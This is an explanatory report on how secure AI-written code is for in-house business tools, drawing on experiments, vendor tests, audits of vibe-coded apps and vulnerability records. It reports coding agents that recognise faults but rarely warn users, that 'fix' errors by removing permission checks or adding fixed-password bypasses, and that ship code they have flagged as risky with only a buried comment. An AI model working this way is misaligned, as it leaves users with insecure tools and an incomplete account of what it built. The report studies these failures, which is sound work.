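Telling agents to follow the existing structure and code style increased the harm from insecure existing code. In the first experiment, it doubled GLM 5.3's drop to 9.0 points, and in the second it widened the gaps to between 39 and 55 points. In the C and C++ projects, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general reminder about security each narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68.0% of the time when it was insecure. In the first experiment, agents given the warning benefited less from secure surrounding code than agents told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on existing code, whether or not it was secure.

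After GLM 5.3, Opus 5.5 and Astra had reproduced the fault in C and C++ code, Sun and colleagues asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the fault in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar faulty code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. An agent's account of its reasons is weak evidence alone, but here it agrees with the comparison of surroundings.

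Unless asked, the agents hardly ever mentioned the problem. Opus 5.5 warned the user at the end of its work in 11.8% of the faulty cases, Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. Asking an agent to review what it has just written may therefore help a lot, and it takes little effort. But the 69.9% comes only from code that was known to be faulty, so it doesn't show how often an agent would report a fault in sound code.

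#### What this means for copied tools

Suppose the personnel department asks an agent for a leave-booking tool that works the same way as the expense tool. That request is close to the instruction that made agents copy more faults. If the expense tool lets any manager approve anyone's claim, the leave tool may let any manager approve anyone's holiday. Sun and colleagues found that faults carry over mainly when they are relevant to the new task, and both of these tools handle approvals within the same company.

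The leave tool then becomes another example for the next agent to read. In the first experiment, when the researchers told agents to follow the existing style, five insecure neighbours did more harm than one. Sun and colleagues expect faults to build up this way over many rounds of work, but they tested only one round, so we don't know how quickly this happens. A firm that repairs its expense tool would still have to find and repair every tool that staff modelled on it.

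The same mechanism can also help the firm, since secure examples improved the results. If a firm can afford an expert review of only one tool, it may do best to pick the one that others are about to copy and have it reviewed before they do.

### Scripts for office chores

Many people who can't program will ask for something smaller than an expense system. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (July 2026), Kahn and Hastings gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for three such jobs: collecting product prices from a website, sending personalised emails to a list of people, and sorting new files into folders. The three assistants produced nine scripts in all.

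Kahn and Hastings report that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities. They counted 17 kinds of fault, of which 14 appeared in the code of at least two assistants and nine in the code of all three. One of the most serious was in a price-collecting script that would fetch any address it received, which could include pages on the company's internal network. The file-sorting scripts moved files wherever a settings file specified, so someone who could alter the settings could make a script put files where they didn't belong. They conclude that the risk comes from the kind of task, not the choice of assistant.

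The evidence for "every script" is weaker than it sounds. One AI tool, Claude Code, did all the reviewing and was told to list at most five problems per script. It found 45 problems in nine scripts, the maximum allowed, so it may have stopped early or padded its lists. Nobody checked the findings by hand or tried to exploit them. Some, such as leftover code that never runs, are poor workmanship more than security weaknesses. Claude Code also grouped the 45 findings into 17 categories, so the overlap between assistants depends partly on how broad those categories are.

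The requests weren't quite what a beginner would type either, since they named particular code libraries and specified where to store the email password. Some of the shared faults may come from these details, because any assistant asked for a script that takes any web address is prone to the same oversight. Each assistant also had only one attempt at each script, and Kahn and Hastings cite ChatGPT as GPT-4o, an old model by July 2026. The study is a good reason to have someone check office scripts before staff rely on them, but it can't show how often current agents make these faults or whether one agent is safer than another.

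### Tests by companies that sell security

Several security companies have run larger tests. The most familiar result is probably Veracode's, from 2025. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), more than 100 models worked on 80 coding tasks and introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases. Veracode sells application security, so it gains customers if firms distrust AI-written code.

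The latest update to Veracode's tests is from 28 July 2026. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% and describes progress as stalled. But this average covers every model tested since the programme began, so a few better models barely change it. Among the 11 new models in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the time and six others passed between 50% and 53% of the time, so "stalled" is a fair description of those six but not of GPT-5.5. The tests are also fairly narrow, covering four programming languages and four categories of vulnerability, according to Veracode.

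GPT-5.5 scored only 24.0% in Endor Labs' April test with Cursor. The two figures don't conflict, because scores depend on the test, and Endor Labs requires working code and uses tasks that human programmers had already got wrong.

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), published in May by the security consultancy IOActive, tested 27 models and coding tools with 730 requests that did not mention security. Automated static analysis graded the code, with half marks for incomplete protection, and the average score was 58.9%. Flood is a consultant at IOActive, which, like Veracode, has a commercial interest in a poor result.

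In Flood's results, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored higher inside a coding tool than on their own. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% alone and 78.7% in the Codex app. Adding a set of security instructions, which Codex calls a skill, raised its score to 83.8%, the highest in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% alone and 63.4% in Claude Code. Tests of models on their own may therefore understate how well complete agents perform.

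Some of Flood's rankings are odd, however. StarCoder2, a small open model, came fourth, ahead of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on their own. The grades measure only security, so a weak model could score well by writing code that does less and has fewer places for security flaws. Some of the report's totals are also inconsistent, with the average given as 58.9% in one place and 58.1% in another. The large differences between tools seem more reliable than the order of the models.

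Bushell-Embling (2026), in *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses*, reports that Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training for developers, examined 1,760 whole programs written by 16 models. It found an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities in each, 4.3 of them severe. The most common was writing sensitive information into log files. An expense tool could easily do this, for example by logging bank details whenever a payment fails.

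An average of 15 would be alarming in a short script but less surprising in a large system, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the codebases. Secure Code Warrior also says that each model makes a predictable mix of mistakes and that none is consistently the most secure. Kahn and Hastings reached a similar view from a much smaller sample. This conclusion is convenient for Secure Code Warrior, a training company, because if no model is safe to pick, developers have to learn what to look for. Its chief executive, Pieter Danhieux, makes the same case, arguing that developers won't abandon their preferred model over a security score.

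### What the tests leave out

Agents in the academic tests work in sealed containers, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. In a company, the harm depends on what the program is allowed to do. Kahn and Hastings point out that office scripts often run with all the permissions of whoever starts them. A script that puts files in the wrong place does much more harm on a shared drive full of contracts than on an empty laptop. The setting can also make a fault less serious than a test suggests. If only 12 people can reach a tool, and only through the company's login system, an outside attacker has to get past the login system first.

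A firm's real records contain duplicate employees, managers who have left and claims entered by hand years ago. An approval check that works on tidy test data may fail when an employee has no manager on file. Company rules are also missing from the benchmarks, because the tests can check a rule only if the task states or clearly implies it.

Benchmarks also examine the code only once, when the agent finishes. An in-house tool keeps changing as people ask for another report or a new approval step. Any of these changes could remove a check that the first version had, so a good score for that version doesn't show that later ones are secure.

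Finally, nobody corrects the agent's work before the researchers grade it, so code that a professional programmer reviews could score much better. Zhao and colleagues grade the first attempt on purpose because they think people who vibe code usually want something that works immediately, which describes the analyst reasonably well.

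## Security audits of AI-built applications in use

Audits of applications already online show which faults remain when real visitors arrive. By then, an application has usually been through many rounds of changes, so its builder has had chances to notice faults and ask for repairs. These audits also cover software that people wanted for themselves, rather than tasks that researchers wrote.

### An audit of 200 applications

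*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the most detailed audit of this kind. The researchers searched GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a website that turns plain-language descriptions into working apps. They found 74,800 projects and removed those that were very small, very large or poorly documented. They then kept only projects where an AI agent had made the first commit (a saved change to the code) and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines.

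That left 9,041 applications, more than 96% of them web applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between its first and last commits. Of the web applications, 984 were running at a public address, and Deng and colleagues picked 200 of these at random.

Two AI agents each audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. They reported 11,150 possible faults in total. Merging duplicates and dropping faults not introduced by the AI that built the application reduced these to 2,125. Another agent then checked whether an outsider could trigger each fault and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently examined each remaining fault and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

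The merged AI reports listed nearly twice as many faults as Deng and colleagues counted after checking. To test whether their method missed much, they had two outside researchers examine 20 applications without seeing the reports, and the researchers found no additional faults. They also tried the method on Juice Shop, a practice application with known faults, and it found 95.7% of them.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, with a median of six among those affected. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity. The three most common types were broken access control (64% of applications), injection (54%) and authentication failures (51.5%), which are also the three that threaten the expense tool. One application, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

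Small applications had fewer faults in total but more per line of code. Those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.13 faults (0.85 per thousand lines), while those with over 20,000 lines averaged 12.38 (0.22 per thousand lines). The averages for the smallest group are rough because it included only 15 of the 200 applications, but they give no reason to assume that a short program like the analyst's is safe.

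#### What the 91% can be compared with

Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications in the same way, so the study can't show that AI-built applications are worse. Its 64% for broken access control isn't directly comparable with OWASP's 3.73%, because OWASP's mostly automated tests are less thorough than four AI audits and a human review with access to the source code. The researchers also warn against a direct comparison.

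The sample also differs from business software. The developers had all made their code public, and many of the projects may be hobbies or demonstrations with few visitors. A critical fault does little harm in an application that holds no one's data. Because the study first appeared in June 2026, most of the applications were built by agents older than the current ones.

### How the faults arose

For each fault, two of the researchers read the code, its comments and its change history, and described in their own words how the fault got there. They then grouped these descriptions under eight causes.

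| Cause | Share of faults | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules: safe software needed a rule that nobody had stated | 55.5% | An application displayed text from an outside service without first making it harmless |
| Demo-oriented design: the agent built something to show, not to rely on | 14.7% | An application "encrypted" login tokens with an encoding that anyone can reverse |
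| Incomplete change propagation: a protection reached only part of the program | 9.3% | The agent added an access check for new functions and left 11 older ones without it |
| Function-fix side effects: the agent removed an error by weakening a protection | 8.4% | When the login service failed, the agent added a way around it with a fixed password |
| User-dependent security: the agent left a necessary step to the user | 6.1% | An application saved copies of its database as files, and the user published them with the code |
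| Forgotten obligations: the agent put off a task and never returned to it | 4.2% | A login page let people in without checking the password, which a note in the code left for later |
| Hallucination: the agent relied on something that does not exist | 1.1% | The code called a non-existent encryption function, and the application carried on without encryption |
| Insecure instructions: the user asked for something unsafe | 0.8% | A project's written instructions said to protect a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

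The largest group is directly relevant to the expense tool, because an analyst who asks for claims, approvals and a payment file is unlikely to specify that the server must check every request or that nobody may approve their own claim.

Faults introduced while fixing an error are especially easy to miss, because the analyst sees an improvement. Suppose finance staff can't open a report, and the analyst pastes the error message into the chat. If the agent fixes this by removing the permission check, the report opens, and the analyst may not notice that the check is gone.

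Deng and colleagues worked from the code and its history, and generally could not see what users had typed to the agent. They acknowledge that this hides most insecure instructions, which they could count only when someone had saved them in the project or a comment mentioned them. It must also make the 55.5% figure less certain, because some users may have stated the rule in a chat and the agent may have ignored it. That would be a different failure from the agent never being told the rule.

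### Making the same request again

Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the faults, covering every cause except hallucination, to find out what would have prevented them. They restored each project to its state before the fault appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar fault came back.

In the baseline, the agent used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and received a short request like one a non-expert would write. Each of the seven other set-ups changed one thing. The researchers ran each of the 70 tasks three times in each of the eight set-ups, for 1,680 runs.

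| Set-up | Runs in which the fault returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
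| Request contains detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

As in SusVibes, every task is known to have gone wrong before, so the 25.7% rate does not apply to new features in general.

Asking for production-ready code takes the least effort of the improvements in the table, and the analyst could do it without knowing anything about security. It reduced faults involving hidden security rules from 24.2% of runs to 6.1%. Apparently the agent could already apply many of these unstated rules, and did so when the request suggested that the software was for real use. The request didn't help when the instructions themselves were unsafe. Faults from those instructions appeared in three of 12 runs instead of one, but that is too few runs to tell whether the request made them more common.

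Deng and colleagues noticed that agents followed detailed technical requests more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. This doesn't mean that experts get worse code, because the researchers left the relevant security requirement out of every request, and an expert might well include it. But it suggests that a firm can do harm by giving its agent a long specification that covers everything except security.

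Several other differences are too small to mean much. The fault returned in 54 of 210 baseline runs, in 50 when the request included a review and in 55 with the stronger model. Sun and colleagues got better results from asking for a review, but they asked a separate question after the work was finished and needed only an answer. Here the instruction was part of the original request and the agent had to find and repair the fault, so asking separately at the end may be the better practice.

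In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, three identical runs gave different results. Two employees could therefore ask the same agent for the same tool, and only one of them might get a secure version.

In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a fault (20.7%), the agent had noted the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. These cases are harder to attribute to a lack of skill than those where the agent never thought of the check. An agent that clearly warns its user and leaves the decision to them may be doing what the user would want, but a comment inside the code doesn't warn the analyst, who will never read it.

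### Applications that anyone could open

Attackers can get into many exposed applications without finding a fault in the code, because the person who published them left them open to everyone. In May 2026 RedAccess, an Israeli security company, reported about 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, which are tools for building or hosting apps. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, around 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. RedAccess found the assets while investigating unauthorised use of AI tools by its customers' staff.

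Some of the exposed apps were plainly internal tools. Axios independently confirmed that outsiders could access a health company's internal application about clinical trials in Britain, a shipping company's schedule of vessels and ports, a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted customer conversations. RedAccess also described a hospital app with patient complaints, staff schedules and summaries of doctor-patient conversations.

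The totals are less certain than these examples. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) describes the 380,000 as applications "and other assets", so not all of them are applications. askhoma's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, a repost of WIRED's article, uses the 5,000 figure differently. It reports that more than 5,000 apps had virtually no security or authentication and that around 40% of them exposed sensitive data, which would be about 2,000. On either count, the sensitive cases are a small fraction of the 380,000.

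#### The platforms' objections

Three platforms objected to how RedAccess had reported its findings. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said RedAccess gave the company only 24 hours' notice before going to the press and did not provide a list of affected users. Lovable said the report it received contained no addresses or technical details it could investigate. Wix, which owns Base44, accused RedAccess of deliberately withholding the addresses and said the owners of two of the apps had made the apps public on purpose. Netlify did not reply to Axios.

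Replit and Wix also disputed that a public app is a security failure. Masad said that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click, and that it is "expected behavior" for people to be able to open a public app. Wix compared such an app to a public web page, which has not been breached just because people can see it.

The word "breach" may not fit the RedAccess case, because it normally means that someone got past a protection, and a visitor who opens a public page has not. If a bank employee publishes a page of financial figures with its visibility set to public, the platform has worked as designed, but the figures are still on the open web. The OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, counts the case as an incident because of the data exposed, regardless of the visibility setting.

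The argument that users chose to make their apps public is weaker where apps are public by default. Researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps accessible to everyone unless the user changed a setting, so an app built with one of them could be public without anyone having decided to publish it. Changing the setting takes one click, but users have to know it exists. Several of the apps also went offline after their owners heard about them, which suggests that those owners had not meant to publish them. An employee who does choose "public" may still have no authority to publish the company's records.

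Lovable's own explanations show how unclear the word "public" can be. In April 2026 a researcher showed that outsiders could obtain the source code of some older Lovable projects, which contained database passwords. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the company first called the exposure "intentional behaviour", then said its documentation had been unclear about what "public" meant, and later that day partly apologised. A user could have wanted the app to be public without wanting to publish its code.

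An app can also expose its data when its owner has tried to restrict access. CVE-2025-48757 concerns apps made with Lovable up to April 2025 whose databases had inadequate rules about who could read and change which records, so strangers could do both without logging in. Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data (Intruder, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). A firm can fix an app that is public by mistake by changing a setting, but an app with inadequate rules stays exposed until somebody corrects them.

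### Later scans and new defaults

Scans since May have found the same problems. In November the security company Claroc checked 37,571 live apps made with Grok Build, the app builder of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). According to KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026), 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators, but about one in ten contained internal or personal data, and Claroc rated around 2% as severe or critical. Staff of SpaceXSI and X had made 24 of the open apps, and 30 outside organisations, including six Fortune 500 companies, had made others. One open app was a time-recording tool with 18 accounts and their passwords in plain text.

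Much of this is due to the sharing menu. Grok apps are private until someone publishes them, but in the account Claroc used, the menu then defaulted to "Anyone with the link". People often treat such a link as private, although others can look up the addresses of published apps in databases of web names. SpaceXSI replied that publishing takes several steps and that its own employees' accounts default to "Only you". It took down its staff's 24 apps but left the others online. ChatGPT, which Claroc tried for comparison, set shared apps to "Only me".

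Another November study, by the Hamburg security company Crissy Field with the newspaper Handelsblatt, found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that 34,545 of them kept their data in Supabase, a hosted database service, and that 24,664 of those (71%) sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in. The 71% is not a leak rate, because some apps have to send records to everyone, as a shop does with its product list. Email addresses appeared in the records of 7,403 projects, though some were public contact addresses or test data. Other data was clearly not meant to be public, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers.

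A wider scan gives a lower figure. A September study by the security company UpGuard, cited in Abbi Labs' *security monitoring for AI-built apps*, checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables anyone could read, or roughly 5%. More than half of these databases held personal data. UpGuard did not limit its scan to AI-built sites, and it requested only one commonly named table from each site, so it will have missed other exposed tables.

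What an audit counts matters as much as which sites it scans. Symbiotic Security's *we scanned 1 072 vibe coded apps* reports that 98% of the apps had at least one flaw, but many of these flaws were minor. A stranger could delete records in 172 of the apps (16%), which is a far more useful figure for judging the risk. Symbiotic Security, Claroc, Crissy Field, UpGuard and Abbi Labs all sell security services or products, so alarming results help their business.

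These problems predate coding agents. Willison (2024), in *18th March 2024*, described a scan that found over 124 million unprotected records on 900 sites built with Firebase, a similar service from Google, and attributed the problem to mistakes by development teams. Only 24% of the site owners the researchers contacted fixed the problem. People using AI builders now seem to be making the same mistakes, and they are less likely than development teams to recognise them.

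Some defaults have improved. Lovable now runs a quick security scan whenever someone publishes an app, which looks for missing access rules among other things, though users have to start its more thorough scan themselves. Since 30 October 2026, Supabase no longer makes new tables reachable from outside by default, according to Abbi Labs. Supabase did not change access to existing tables, so a firm whose staff built tools last year would have to check those tools itself.

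### What a company login changes

Deng and colleagues audited only applications at public addresses and scanned only what strangers could reach. In-house tools normally sit behind a company login, and no comparable audit of them exists, so any claim about them has to be inferred from the public applications.

A firm has to know that an internal app has a login before relying on it for security. Axios could open the health company's trials application and the bank's figures, although both were internal. UpGuard's *Streamlit* found thousands of data leaks from small AI projects that people had put online with Streamlit, a framework that turns scripts into web apps. It compares these projects to the unofficial tools that staff build inside consultancies. The person who makes such an app considers it internal because only colleagues have the address.

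In many apps built on Supabase, the visitor's browser queries the database directly, and the database's own rules determine which records it returns. If those rules are missing, a login page does very little to protect the data.

Agents also make mistakes in the login. When Claroc asked Grok for a team login in a test app, Grok wrote one that added anyone with a Google account to the team before checking whether they were a member. Some of the apps RedAccess found let in anyone who signed up with an email address. Sometimes the platform is at fault. AnIntent's *Vibe-Coded Apps Are Leaking Corporate and Medical Data Across the Open Web* reports that in July 2025 the security company Wiz found a way for outsiders to create verified accounts on private Base44 apps, and that Base44 fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

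But if the expense tool used the company's existing login, and its server and database refused every request from anyone who hadn't logged in, almost everything that RedAccess and Claroc reported would become impossible. Only the 300 employees and anyone who got hold of their accounts could exploit a fault in the code, rather than everyone on the internet. Authentication failures made up 14.84% of the faults in the audit, and many of them would also matter less.

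Broken access control, the most common type of fault, would largely remain. The login identifies the user, but the tool still has to restrict which claims that person can see and approve.

This can cause harm even when nobody acts dishonestly. If the tool gives every manager the same access, a sales manager may open claims from the personnel department and learn who is travelling to a disciplinary hearing or a medical appointment. Professional programmers make this kind of mistake too. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* describes a missing ownership check in Supabase's own management software, where the program could check one organisation's privacy settings while reading another organisation's data. Anthropic found the flaw by analysing the code and had not yet reproduced it in a running system.

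A stolen account makes the same missing check more harmful. An attacker with a warehouse worker's password should be able to see only that worker's claims. Without checks inside the tool, the attacker can see everyone's bank details and perhaps change where the payments go.

Injection also remains possible behind a login, because employees can type into the tool and some of the text in it comes from outside. For example, an employee may enter text from a supplier's invoice or a customer's email, whose senders never log in.

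The company has one advantage over a public website because it knows its users. An employee who misuses the tool risks their job, and a log of who did what would reveal the misuse. But 28.5% of the applications in the audit had faults in their security logging.

The 91% shouldn't be applied to in-house tools, because it is harder to judge how often they have such faults. They could be more secure than the audited applications, since some firms have professionals build them or use platforms with ready-made access controls. Many of the same faults would also be rated less severe behind a login, though Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,186 an outsider could exploit without an account.

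The main cause of the faults probably also applies to internal business software, and it may be worse there. An agent can learn from its training that software should never store passwords in plain text, and a request for production-ready code seems to prompt it to apply such rules. But it can't learn from training that a particular company requires a second signature on claims over a certain amount. Better models should make fewer general mistakes but still miss the company's own rules unless someone states them.

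The analyst can find some of these faults without reading any code. KIberblick advises testing an app with an account that should have no rights in it. For the expense tool, a colleague from another department could log in and try to open and approve other people's claims. If the colleague succeeds, the tool has a serious fault. If not, the tool may only be hiding the buttons, and someone with more expertise would need to check whether the server refuses the same request sent another way.

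## Records of AI-written code and its known faults

The audits show what was wrong with particular applications, but not whether people would have written them any better. Public code repositories can help answer that because they record who made each change, including later repairs. Researchers have used these records to compare faults in AI-written and human-written code across thousands of projects. They first have to identify the AI-written code, which is difficult.

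### Telling AI-written code from human code

The easiest evidence of an agent's involvement to use is a signature. Claude Code can add a line to each commit that names Claude as co-author, and some other agents commit from their own accounts. A signature is good evidence that an agent took part, but a missing one is only weak evidence that no agent did. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code users can replace the line with any text, Cursor users can switch theirs off, and the default for Copilot in one popular editor changed in three consecutive releases. A fall in signed commits may therefore reflect only a change in settings. Counts based on signatures are a lower bound on agents' involvement, and "human" in such data means only that nobody found a trace of an agent.

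Some researchers instead search for comments that credit an AI, such as "written with ChatGPT". This finds code pasted from a chat window, even though such code carries no signature. It misses AI-written code that has no such comment, and the comments don't show where the AI's code ends and a person's begins.

A classifier is a program that guesses the author from the code itself, without needing signatures or comments. Horikawa and colleagues tested classifiers on commits from 1,226 repositories, after removing the signatures. Agents had made about 6% of the commits. When the best classifier flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right only 33% of the time. It relied mainly on the message that accompanies a commit, since a typical Claude Code message has 73 words and a typical human one has 10. Among commits of similar size, the classifiers recognised Claude Code's work only slightly better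 than chance.

### Faults in code that people credited to AI

Schreiber and Tippe (2025) used the comment method in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. They searched GitHub in February 2024 and collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, then dropped those where the search words appeared outside a comment. Static analysis of the remaining 7,117 files found at least one weakness from the CWE catalogue in 861 (12.1%). The programming language seemed to matter more than the AI tool. Between 16% and 19% of Python files from ChatGPT and Copilot had a weakness, compared with about 9% of their JavaScript files.

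The 12.1% includes some faults that no attacker could use. In Python files credited to Copilot, 57% of the weaknesses were values that the program stored and never used, which is rarely dangerous. The scanner will also have missed some real flaws. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything after the comment as AI-written, but the first security-relevant fault typically came 43 lines later, by which point a person may have been writing the code.

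The sample contains no human-written files for comparison, and ChatGPT produced more than 91% of its files. Because the sample predates the agents that firms now use, we can't use it to estimate how often those agents make mistakes.

### Faults that a classifier attributed to AI

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, compared vulnerabilities introduced by AI and by people. They combined five existing detectors into one classifier and applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, from 2022 to mid-2025, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries. They attribute over 75% of the vulnerabilities to people. Median severity was about the same, at 7.0 for AI and 7.1 for people on a ten-point scale. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the vulnerabilities attributed to AI over a network, compared with 80.8% of those attributed to people.

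These results depend on a classifier that was right 71.8% of the time in testing. The published error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written. If it makes errors at the same rate in real projects, it would attribute more than a quarter of all vulnerabilities to AI even if AI had caused none. It actually attributed less than a quarter to AI. It also put AI's contribution to code at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT didn't come out until late that year, so it must be mislabeling a lot of human code as AI-written.

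Such errors also make the two groups look more alike than they are, because each contains many files that belong in the other. The similar severity scores are therefore weak evidence that AI and people make equally serious mistakes.

### Counting registered vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* collects published security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. It then finds the earlier commits that wrote the faulty lines and checks them for signatures of 40 AI tools. A commit with an AI tool's signature may only have touched the same file, so the tracker uses an AI model to judge whether it caused the vulnerability.

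Vibe Security Radar's latest published count, covering 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, is 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The tracker scanned 46,831 advisories and could trace a repair for only 24% of them. By its own account, it cannot cover closed-source code or vulnerabilities without a public repair, which excludes nearly all in-house tools.

AI's share of vulnerabilities can't be calculated by dividing 78 by 46,831, which gives 0.2%, because the tracker's count is a lower bound. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, said this about an earlier count of 74 in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and seems to be heavily vibe-coded. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because most traces of AI are gone from the project's history. From projects like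 this, Zhao estimated that the real total was five to ten times the earlier count, or roughly 370 to 740. This is an informed guess that depends on how typical OpenClaw is.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six AI-linked vulnerabilities for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. But the total number of advisories was growing too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's database gained 10,492 reviewed advisories between January and 23 September 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. The rise in AI-linked vulnerabilities therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible for a growing share of all vulnerabilities.

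Agents also repair vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues examined the commits that advisories cite, which are usually the repairs, and found 448 advisories with a commit that directly credited an agent. Comparing this with the 78 on Georgia Tech's list doesn't show that agents fix more vulnerabilities than they introduce, because the two counts cover different periods and many of the vulnerabilities that agents repair probably date from before anyone used agents. Faults that agents introduce now may also take years to reach the register.

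### Whether AI code has several times more faults

CodeRabbit's research found 1.57 times as many security issues in AI-written code as in human code, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*. The common claim that AI-written code has nearly three times as many security flaws applies the ratio for the worst category to all of them. Patel (2025) makes this claim in the headline of *The 2.74× Problem*, a post on a security company's blog, but the article attributes the 2.74 to one type of flaw, cross-site scripting. Its source, CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), says that security issues were "up to" 2.74 times higher.

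The smaller ratios should also be read with some caution. CodeRabbit examined 470 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It found signs of AI in 320 and assumed that people had written the other 150. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request and the human group 6.45, which is the source of the other well-known figure, 1.7 times as many issues. The issues include poor naming and formatting as well as bugs.

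CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request, not per line. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit changed 21. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were also larger, they could contain more issues in total but fewer per line. Any unsigned AI work in the human group would cause the opposite error by making the gap look smaller. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool and recommends it at the end of its report.

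Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared human and AI code without having to guess who wrote it. They took human-written functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from open-source projects and had AI models write a new version of each from its description, producing 787,562 pairs. The AI versions were about half as long. In Python and Java, static analysis found more security weaknesses in the AI code, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more high-severity memory faults. Most of the models are now old, but Improta and colleagues also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set chosen for being prone to faults. About a third of its answers had security findings. Newer models therefore still make these mistakes, though this test doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary work.

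Studies of agents working in real projects are more favourable to AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or keys written into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain a commit that introduced a bug. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than people's, although results varied between agents. For all three agents it compared, a bug fix followed an AI commit less often than chance would predict.

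AI-written code is newer on average, so people have had less time to find its bugs. More importantly for in-house tools, the maintainers of established projects can reject an agent's work or correct it before accepting it. These studies therefore measure the combined work of agents and reviewers, but the analyst building an in-house tool has no reviewer.

Whether AI-written code has more faults than human-written code seems to depend on the language, the type of fault and how much checking the code gets. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that it has several times more. Nobody has compared unreviewed internal tools with the commercial products they replace.

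### How 12% and 91% can both be right

Published fault rates seem to contradict each other. Schreiber and Tippe found a weakness in 12.1% of files, while Deng and colleagues found a vulnerability in 91% of applications. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports a 56% pass rate from Veracode, so models failed 44% of the time.

Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. An application has many files, and one faulty file is enough to make the whole application vulnerable. If each file independently had a 12.1% chance of containing a fault, an application of 20 files would have about a 92% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.879²⁰ ≈ 0.92).

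The close match with the 91% is partly luck. Schreiber and Tippe's files averaged about 160 lines, so the median application in the audit, at 8,254 lines, is as long as about 50 of them. The same calculation for 50 files gives 99.8%.

The calculation also assumes that every file has the same chance of a fault, and that a fault in one file does not make a fault in the next more likely. It assumes that the files in an application resemble the ones in the sample, and that "fault" means the same thing in both studies. None of these assumptions is quite true. For example, an unused value counts as a weakness in the file study but would not count in the audit, while the audit found many access control faults that a scanner would miss.

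The assumption that files are faulty independently of each other affects the answer most. The table shows the chance of at least one faulty file when 12.1% of all files are faulty but the faults are spread in different ways.

| How the faults are spread | 5 files | 20 files | 50 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file has the same chance, independently | 48% | 92% | 99.8% |
| In half of applications each file has a 2% chance, and in the other half 22.2% | 41% | 66% | 82% |
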